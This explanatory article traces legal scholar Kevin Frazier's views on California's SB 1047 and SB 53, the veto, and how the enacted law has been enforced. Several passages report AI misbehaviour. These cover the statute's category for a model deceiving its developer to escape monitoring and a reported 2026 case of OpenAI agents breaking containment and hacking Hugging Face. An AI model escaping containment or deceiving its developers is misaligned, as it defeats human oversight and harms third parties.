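# Kevin Frazier on California's Frontier AI Bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

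## Frazier and the two California bills

Kevin Frazier is an American legal scholar who writes, teaches and broadcasts about the regulation of artificial intelligence. He has objected to parts of both SB 1047 and SB 53, California's two attempts to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. He also argues on constitutional grounds against state rules on how developers build these models. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

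In American constitutional law, preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The dormant Commerce Clause is the doctrine that the Constitution limits state laws burdening interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers often invoke it against extraterritorial regulation, meaning state laws that in effect govern people or conduct outside the state.

### Frazier's posts

While the legislature debated SB 1047 in 2024, Frazier was an assistant professor at St. Thomas University College of Law in Florida. He also helped direct the Center for Law and AI Risk and held a Tarbell Fellowship that year, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Kevin Frazier*. The fellowship was at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The Lawfare podcast episode *Kevin Frazier on Prioritizing AI Research* presents a paper he wrote there, in whose title he calls for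 international AI research, "Not Regulations".

AI Frontiers' *Kevin Frazier*, which lists his articles from April to June 2025, identifies him as the first AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas School of Law. His current faculty page, Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier*, describes him as a lecturer and director of the school's AI Innovation and Law Program. He is also a senior editor at Lawfare and co-hosts Scaling Laws, a podcast on AI policy. Before his academic career, he worked for an Oregon governor, held roles at Google and Cloudflare, and clerked at the Montana Supreme Court. He has testified before Congress three times, including at a September 2025 House hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?"

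Frazier also has posts at three policy institutes. The Cato Institute (2026), which promotes limited government and free markets, announced on February 6, 2026 that he had joined as an adjunct research fellow, and noted that he was already a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute. In the announcement, Frazier warned against "reactionary, heavy-handed regulations". The Civitas Institute's page *Kevin Frazier* also lists him as a senior fellow.

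### SB 1047

Both of Wiener's bills use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under the law. The final text of the first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training computation exceeded 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

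The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a new purpose. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would itself have become a regulated developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have revised the two compute figures every year, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

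The bill aimed to prevent what it termed "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
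- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

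Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited the developer from releasing the model, or from using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance.

The shutdown duty covered only models and copies under the developer's control. This mattered for open-weight models, often called open source in public debate, because anyone can download, run and modify their numerical parameters. A developer did not need to be able to shut down copies on other people's machines. The duty of care was wider, covering unmodified copies and some modified versions, whoever ran them.

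That duty was to take "reasonable care", the ordinary legal standard of how careful a sensible person or firm must be. Under the bill, a court would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

An earlier version of SB 1047 required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June of that year. The later wording required care, which concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result. The June version would also have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' certifications, accredit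 auditors and charge fees. The final text dropped the division and would have had developers report to the attorney general instead.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models was all that remained of the new bureaucracy. Its seats included one each for the open-source community, the AI industry, and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The Government Operations Agency would have written the new thresholds, the audit rules and guidance on preventing critical harm, all subject to the board's approval.

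From January 1, 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to hire an independent auditor each year. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. An event such as the theft of a model's parameters, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt.

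The bill protected employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical-harm risks. These protections applied even if the dangerous model was too small to fall under the bill's other provisions.

The largest fines applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For these, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an injunction.

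### The veto and the working group

SB 1047 passed both houses at the end of August 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had given it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would hold a large model to strict standards even for "the most basic functions".

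Newsom remained open to state regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such approach to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Senator Scott Wiener responded to the veto in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not offered this input in time to amend it. He also said he would work with the governor's new group of AI experts.

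That group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, traces the design of SB 53 to the group's work. Under the "trust but verify" approach, companies develop their own ways to manage risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The aim is to give lawmakers better evidence before they decide on stricter rules.

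Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. On July 9, he announced amendments that turned it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, in a release titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Nearly all the later changes favored the industry. *SB 53* (2025), a September 11 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists them. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

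Anthropic supported the narrowed bill, but two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

### SB 53

The enacted statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but has no cost test. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other training. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

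The statute replaces critical harm with "catastrophic risk," which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

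Large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the document in which they describe how they handle catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten subjects for it, including:

- the capability levels at which the developer considers a model potentially catastrophic, and the safeguards it then applies;
- the use of outside evaluators;
- the security of unreleased models;
- risks from the developer's own internal use of its models, including a model that gets around its overseers.

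SB 53 lets each developer decide what goes into its published framework. The bill sets no safety standard of its own and has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. But a developer that doesn't follow its framework violates the law.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report is short and gives basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models.

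Developers of both sizes must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is much narrower than in SB 1047. It covers access to or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed yet.

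A case in July 2026 showed how much this excludes. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

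SB 53's new whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

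The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty section names only large frontier developers. The legislature decides whether to change the definitions, and the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations each year. Both bills also included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, called CalCompute, which depended on separate funding.

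### Two developers under the two laws

Suppose two unaffiliated companies each train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million. One had $600 million in revenue last year and the other had $200 million. SB 53 places different obligations on them because of their revenue, whereas SB 1047 had no revenue test and would have placed the same obligations on both.

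| | $600 million company, SB 53 | $200 million company, SB 53 | Either company, SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | None | Adopt and publish a protocol before training |
| At release | Transparency report with risk summaries | Basic transparency report | Risk assessment; no release at unreasonable risk |
| General duty of care | None | None | Reasonable care |
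| Shutdown capability | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2026 |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Same | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel | No retaliation | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel |
| Largest civil fine | $1 million per violation | None in the penalty section | $15 million, then $45 million, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |

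The result depends on the cost of training and on who owns the company. If the smaller company had spent only $80 million on computation, SB 1047 would not have applied to its model, but its duties under SB 53 would be the same. If a parent company with $400 million in revenue bought the smaller company, their combined revenue of $600 million would make the smaller company a large frontier developer, which would have to publish a framework and could be fined.

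## SB 1047: unclear duties, thresholds and the veto

Frazier discussed SB 1047 at length on two episodes of the Lawfare podcast. On August 5, 2024, he interviewed Wiener on *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja 2024). On October 4, five days after the veto, he was a guest on *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues 2024). Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, hosted that episode, and the other guest was Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center. The October episode shows Frazier's own opinion of the bill more clearly than the August one.

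As a host, Frazier challenged both critics and supporters of the bill. A month before the Wiener interview, he hosted Ball and Rozenshtein, both critics of the bill, on *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues 2024). He asked why California wasn't doing the country a "public service" by tackling the worst cases first and letting Congress fill in the details. When Ball compared AI with electricity, Frazier answered that nobody had feared mass casualties from electricity when it was new, which Rozenshtein doubted. When Frazier interviewed Wiener, most of his questions challenged the bill instead.

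### The interview with Wiener

Frazier and Wiener were discussing an earlier version of the bill, which still required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk and created the Frontier Model Division. Wiener said he was open to dropping the division, as Anthropic had proposed.

Frazier came closest to stating his own view when he told Wiener that the bill still had "a tremendous amount of ambiguity". His example was that it was unclear what would count as a training cost under the $100 million threshold. He also said commentators feared that the big labs would dominate any later refining of the definitions, and asked how Wiener would give small labs a voice. Wiener denied that the bill was especially ambiguous. He said no regulator would be able to rewrite it, and that Google and Meta would hardly oppose a bill that let them capture their regulator.

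Wiener did not say what counted toward the $100 million, but the bill mostly defined it. The definition in the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted only the market price of the computation, not salaries or data. It did not settle smaller questions, such as whether abandoned training runs counted.

Frazier asked Wiener how a developer could prove that a model won't cause critical harm, which "some say" means proving a negative. Wiener replied that "reasonable assurance" did not mean a guarantee. A developer had to test for a real risk of catastrophe and take reasonable steps to reduce it, and the large labs had already promised such testing at the White House and in Seoul. This answers the charge that the bill demanded certainty, but running tests doesn't show that the tests are good enough to justify any assurance.

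Frazier's hardest question concerned open-weight models. Meta had just released Llama 3.1, and Frazier imagined that another lab released an equally capable model and a bad actor abroad modified it, but too little for the law to treat the result as someone else's model. He asked how the lab could give reasonable assurance that this person wouldn't cause a critical harm. Wiener said he wasn't a technologist and that Frazier should ask an expert. He mentioned red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and said Meta claimed to test its open models already. Frazier asked whether Wiener would amend the bill if such assurance proved infeasible, and Wiener said only that his door had been open for a year and a half.

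Frazier raised concerns on both sides of the debate over open-weight models. Minutes earlier, he had asked whether Llama 3.1's abilities called for stricter rules on open models. Wiener said he supported open source and did not want to ban it, but would not exempt it either.

Ten days after the interview appeared, Wiener announced amendments that partly addressed the problem. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. If someone misused a model, the original developer would be liable only if the model had caused or materially enabled the harm. The developer would not be responsible if the misuser could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. So the lab in Frazier's example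 would have had to take sensible precautions against the foreign misuser, without having to give an assurance that they would prevent harm.

Frazier also asked, on behalf of a hypothetical AI developer in Iowa or Louisiana, why they should follow rules made by "a couple of folks in San Francisco" on what is really a federal issue. Wiener answered that such a developer was very unlikely to spend $100 million on a model, and so would fall outside the bill. He agreed that Congress should handle the issue, but said the tech industry had made that impossible, as it had with data privacy and net neutrality.

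The cost threshold would have exempted a small developer in Iowa, but it doesn't settle whether California should regulate developers in other states. Wiener had said shortly before that the bill applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were based, so they would gain nothing by leaving. That rule would also have covered a large lab in Iowa that did business in California.

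Frazier pointed to three federal bills that OpenAI supported, on funding for the US AI Safety Institute, AI education and a shared research resource, but Wiener named nothing Congress could do that would make him pause SB 1047. Wiener said that Congress could override California at any time but had passed almost no major technology law since the 1990s, and that a bill's introduction didn't mean it would pass. He added that a Trump victory could set federal efforts back, because Republicans had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. As Frazier described them, none of the three bills would have required developers to test their models, so passing them would not have replaced SB 1047.

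### Reasonable care

After the veto, Frazier said ambiguity was a big reason the bill was "pretty easy to attack", and found it ironic that Wiener had insisted the language was clear. Citing research from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, he said part of the problem was that no one knew which evaluations would give developers the information they needed to take reasonable care. Ball added that no one knew what "materially enabled" meant.

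Courts regularly apply the standard of reasonable care to new activities, and Frazier accepted that the late change of wording had moved the bill toward a traditional liability regime. But AI developers had few settled practices that a court could use to judge their conduct. Ball thought the amendments helped, because companies would have to publish their safety plans and a court could compare them.

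The bill's timetable partly supports Frazier. Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), fines could apply to violations from January 1, 2026, but the state had until January 1, 2027 to issue its first guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. For a year, developers could have faced fines with only federal guidance, industry practice and one another's plans to guide them.

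The final text also contains a drafting problem that neither Frazier nor Ball raised. The developer's duty extended to certain modified copies of its model, including copies that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars, even though cheap fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. Other clauses suggest that such copies were covered, since the developer's protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A court would have had to reconcile those clauses with the $10 million threshold.

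Frazier was less accurate about enforcement. Rozenshtein summed up the bill as a kind of negligence law that the government could enforce before any specific harm occurred, and Frazier called this a fair reading. By then, the bill allowed injunctions before any harm, but fines for carelessness required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### The fine-tuning rule and Llama

Rozenshtein asked what the bill would have done to open-weight models such as Llama. Frazier said it depended on whom you asked. He explained that anyone who spent $10 million fine-tuning Llama 3 would have become a developer under the bill, with all the duties of one. He said some people considered this a fair compromise, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford worried about academics and nonprofits that build on open models.

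Frazier's example left out the rule's other conditions, most importantly that the original model had to be a covered model itself. Llama 3 was not a covered model. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, well under half the threshold, so a company could have spent $10 million fine-tuning it without falling under the bill.

Spending $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would often not have triggered the bill's duties, because the fine-tuning also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That much computation would cost $30 million at prices where 10^26 operations cost $100 million. The $10 million figure would have mattered only if computation became much cheaper or the state lowered the required number of operations. Frazier described the figure as the point at which duties began, but Calvin presents it as a protection for those two cases,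 a permanent floor that no agency could change and below which nobody who fine-tuned a model would have duties.

Rozenshtein suspected that the bill effectively banned advanced open-weight models, since users can remove any shutdown mechanism. Ball pointed out that the drafters had dropped the shutdown requirement for open models. Frazier replied that a company that fine-tuned a model enough to count as a developer would still need a way to shut its model down. He was right, but the duty covered only copies under that company's control. Ball still did not see how open models with much greater capabilities would be compatible with the bill, because their makers cannot monitor what people do with them.

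Frazier observed only that the politics of open models had changed while the bill was pending, as Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and others came to see them as a check on monopoly. He drew a comparison with Western Union's control of the telegraph.

### Compute thresholds

Ball and Frazier both doubted, for different reasons, that training computation was a good way to identify dangerous models. Ball pointed to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which he said led the benchmarks although it did not appear to meet SB 1047's threshold. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, so it gained ability from computation during use.

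Frazier said the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, had just released a model trained on far less data than usual, but data of much higher quality. He argued that small efforts like this one would rival the leading models without being covered by SB 1047.

Frazier spelled the model's name as O-L-M-O, but he probably meant Molmo. OLMo is the institute's family of text models, first released in February 2024. Molmo, which handles images as well as text, came out on September 25, days before the episode, and the institute promoted it as the product of a small, carefully made set of image descriptions. If so, his example is weaker than it sounds, because the institute built the largest version of Molmo on a language model that Alibaba had already trained on a vast amount of text. The small dataset therefore accounts for only part of what Molmo can do.

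Better evidence came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training R1's base model took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold. This bears out Frazier's prediction that models under the threshold would rival the leading ones. But much of R1's gain came from training it to reason before answering, an explanation that fits Ball's argument better.

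The largest developers kept scaling up anyway. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. A threshold of 10^26 can still identify the companies that use the most computation, but it misses those that reach similar results with less a few months later. SB 53 keeps the figure and still excludes computation during use, but it partly addresses Ball's point by also counting later training, which gave o1 its reasoning ability.

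### The labs, the litmus test and the veto

Frazier also objected to the "outsized role" of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in shaping the bill, and wanted more independent experts to contribute to future legislation. He said that if a bill is judged by whether the labs like it, they will always find a reason to oppose it.

His example was that Wiener had gone on Bloomberg to celebrate a letter in which OpenAI said the bill wasn't so bad. OpenAI in fact opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Anthropic wrote the letter that offered measured approval. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes the company as welcoming the pressure on companies to invest in safety research, but regretting that the state could still set binding rules for auditors.

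Many of the August amendments followed Anthropic's suggestions, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, though Wiener did not accept all of them. Meta and OpenAI fit Frazier's account less well, since they still opposed the amended bill. The labs were not the only organized interest. Ball said the Center for AI Safety had really written the bill, and Frazier noted that the people who brought the idea to Wiener were unusually worried about existential risk.

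Frazier said the bill had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community, where its opponents could not expect a warm welcome. On social media, one side accused its opponents of supporting the end of the world and was accused of hating innovation in return.

Frazier thought the promise of small models might partly explain the veto, because Newsom would want that innovation to continue. He was also amused that Newsom listed the many AI bills he had signed and then rejected this one for the sake of innovation. Rozenshtein found the veto message baffling, because if small models are dangerous too, the remedy is a broader law. Frazier's explanation doesn't resolve this difficulty, since a governor who wanted to protect small developers had a reason to keep SB 1047's high threshold.

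Rozenshtein recommended the analysis by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom had found the bill too narrow, since the governor had warned of its "chilling effect" weeks earlier. He suspected that the veto was due to lobbying, worry about the industry or presidential ambition. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball called the veto wise because the bill attempted too much, but he expected Newsom to regulate AI further. On the podcast, he warned that this could mean separate rules for every use of AI, from dentistry to plumbing.

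### What Frazier asked of Congress

When Rozenshtein asked what should come next, Frazier addressed opponents of SB 1047 who had argued that AI safety was a federal matter. He named Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, and told Congress to "prove it" by legislating. He agreed that a patchwork of state laws was unhelpful, but thought that anyone who urged states not to act should offer the public an alternative.

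The challenge applies more to Rozenshtein and Ball, who had made the federal argument in Lawfare, than to the bill's critics in Congress. Eight California members had urged Newsom to veto the bill, but on different grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024). They called the bill premature and too concerned with hypothetical risks, and wanted lawmakers to address present harms such as deepfakes.

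Frazier suggested that Congress start with a "right to warn", which would let AI company employees tell outsiders about dangers without punishment, or with an AI safety hotline. He had argued for the hotline two weeks before the veto, in MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024). The phrase "right to warn" comes from an open letter that current and former employees of leading AI companies published in June 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047 with that letter. The bill Newsom had just vetoed included part of what Frazier wanted from Congress, since it would have protected employees who told the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Ball also named whistleblower protection as a part of the bill worth keeping.

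Members of Congress have since introduced bills along these lines. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to AIWI, a group that helps AI whistleblowers. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes two more bills. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed that frontier AI companies be able to shut down their models in an emergency. Moran also proposed that developers report safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. Both duties resemble parts of SB 1047.

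Frazier made his demand as someone "sympathetic to a lot of the AI safety arguments". He named two concerns, AI's effects on democracy and on jobs, and SB 1047 addressed neither.

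## SB 53: a narrower law and the fear of copies in other states

Frazier had few complaints about the text of SB 53 and worried mainly that other states would copy it. In *AI Policy Update #3*, a newsletter for AI developers, he called it the "least bad bill" he had seen from the states on frontier AI. Newsom had by then signaled that he would sign it.

### A mild bill with imitators

Frazier noted that the bill spared startups and that the largest labs said they already did much of what it required. He reported a general sense that more information from the labs could lead to better policy. But he left open how California would enforce the law, how burdensome it would be, and whether the information would help prevent harms he called speculative.

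The law's lighter duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue, so startups are not entirely exempt, but very few can afford to train a model above the compute threshold.

Frazier was cautious about SB 53's whistleblower protections, although a year earlier he had asked Congress for a "right to warn". He described the protections as strong, but also reported critics' warning that such rules can discourage hiring and make disgruntled employees hard to fire, without saying whether he agreed. The new rules cover only employees who work on safety risks, so any such effect would be limited to a small part of a lab's staff.

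Frazier thought SB 53 might do little harm to innovation by itself. But he was wary of California's "lead" on AI (the quotation marks are his) because other states might follow it. If they did, labs could soon face "a complex and varied set of related requirements", the kind of patchwork he said was known to chill innovation. Newsom saw this influence as an achievement, and said in a statement from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) that the law showed California to be a national leader.

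Frazier also wrote that California would defer to a federal incident-reporting system at least as strict as its own. SB 53 is less definite, since under it the Office of Emergency Services "may" designate equivalent federal rules. The clause covers only incident reports and does not address differences between California and other states.

### Wiener's return to the podcast

On October 1, 2025, two days after the signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025) discussed the law in a rapid response episode of *Scaling Laws*. Three weeks later, Wiener joined them on the show (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). Frazier told the senator that he came out "a different way on many of these issues", but praised him and his colleagues for deliberately trying to learn from SB 1047. He said this effort spoke well of the legislative process.

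Frazier recalled that critics had accused SB 1047's drafters of being insular and hearing only one side of the safety debate, and he asked what had changed. Wiener rejected the accusation. He had published an outline in 2023, about six months before the bill, and sent it to venture capitalists and others he expected might dislike it, but he got little response. He also sent a draft to people who later opposed the bill, some of whom had told him it looked reasonable.

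After the veto, Wiener started over with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. He waited for the governor's working group before adding anything else. By Wiener's count, the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it.

Frazier was more skeptical when Wiener cited polls, including one that supporters and opponents had run together, in which support for SB 1047 approached 80 percent. He compared AI polling to asking people whether quasars will end the world, which nobody knows but which sounds scary. He then left the subject for another day. His comparison is a fair objection to polls about how likely a catastrophe is, but a weaker one to a poll on whether companies should test their models, since people can hold a view on that without knowing the odds of disaster.

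He also asked why anyone should expect California to implement its law successfully when Colorado had suffered "basically a complete breakdown" over its own AI act. Colorado's law, which the state had already postponed, covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Wiener answered that Attorney General Rob Bonta wanted to enforce California's laws and that the public would notice if a lab ignored them. He predicted "pretty good compliance", with some disputes over what companies could redact as trade secrets. He conceded that enforcement is harder when private citizens cannot sue.

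Colorado is a weak comparison for the burden on companies. Its law covers many kinds of businesses that use AI, while SB 53 covers a few developers, most of which had already promised to write safety policies. Colorado is a better warning about state capacity, because California's emergency office had never had to judge whether an AI model was deceiving its developer.

### Could a company say it has no policy?

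Rozenshtein told Wiener that he and Frazier saw a possible loophole in SB 53. As they read it, a frontier developer could comply by announcing that it had no safety policy. Wiener agreed. He said SB 1047 had been a liability law and "didn't fly", while SB 53 was a transparency law that did not dictate what companies must do. A company that had decided to ignore safety would have to say so, and he expected the embarrassment to deter nearly all companies.

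The statute is stricter than Wiener's description of it, at least for large developers. It requires them to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, defined as documented "technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A web page stating that the company has no such protocols would not meet that definition, and it would give the company nothing to implement. The better reading is that a large developer with no policy breaks the law and can be fined.

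One piece of legislative history supports the opposite reading. In a September 2025 analysis, a California State Assembly committee wrote that the bill simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could comply by saying it doesn't. But a court would probably give more weight to the statute's definition than to a committee's summary.

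SB 53 requires frontier developers with under $500 million in revenue to include only basic facts about the model in their transparency reports. They do not have to disclose anything about their safety policies, although Wiener said they must disclose a summary.

Rozenshtein had a legal reason to like the lenient reading. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let governments require businesses to disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information. If SB 53 only makes companies report what they already do, it fits that rule fairly easily. The stricter reading would require companies to draw up protocols and publish them, which makes the law more effective but gives companies more to challenge. Wiener replied that if safety disclosures violated the First Amendment, so might the financial filings that every public company makes.

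The more realistic danger is a weak framework. The law requires a large developer to describe its approach to outside evaluation, for example, but not to hire an evaluator. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites ratings of companies' published safety frameworks by the nonprofit SaferAI. The best framework scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management.

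### The first year

Developers began publishing compliance frameworks before the law took effect, including Anthropic in December 2025. The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. Because each company writes the rules that bind it, a dispute like this depends on how to interpret the company's framework.

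Outsiders have little means of settling such disputes, and Wiener's prediction of good compliance remains unconfirmed. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and the state's first summary of them is not due until 2027. In August 2026, Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

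The Hugging Face hack was the first serious test of SB 53's incident reporting rules. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why the law may not have required a report. The hack injured nobody, so only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply. That category requires deception that occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had arguably used such deception outside a test, but a hack that did limited financial damage was weak evidence of the greater risk.

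Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that officials often cannot tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the information a report would contain. The public learned of this hack from the two companies, and learned more from outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave access on limited terms. Frazier had asked whether the information gathered under SB 53 would be useful, but in this case the law did not require any.

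OpenAI has since proposed extending the law to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security and reaching confidential data, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Bonta has opened an investigation into the hack. By late September he was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*.

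Frazier's doubts about implementation have held up fairly well. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, has a working channel for incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risks, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But in the Carnegie study published in November 2026, Ziosi, Singer and their co-writers still treat basic matters as choices for California to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They call the law a critical first step and conclude that the state must build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

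### New York, Illinois and the patchwork

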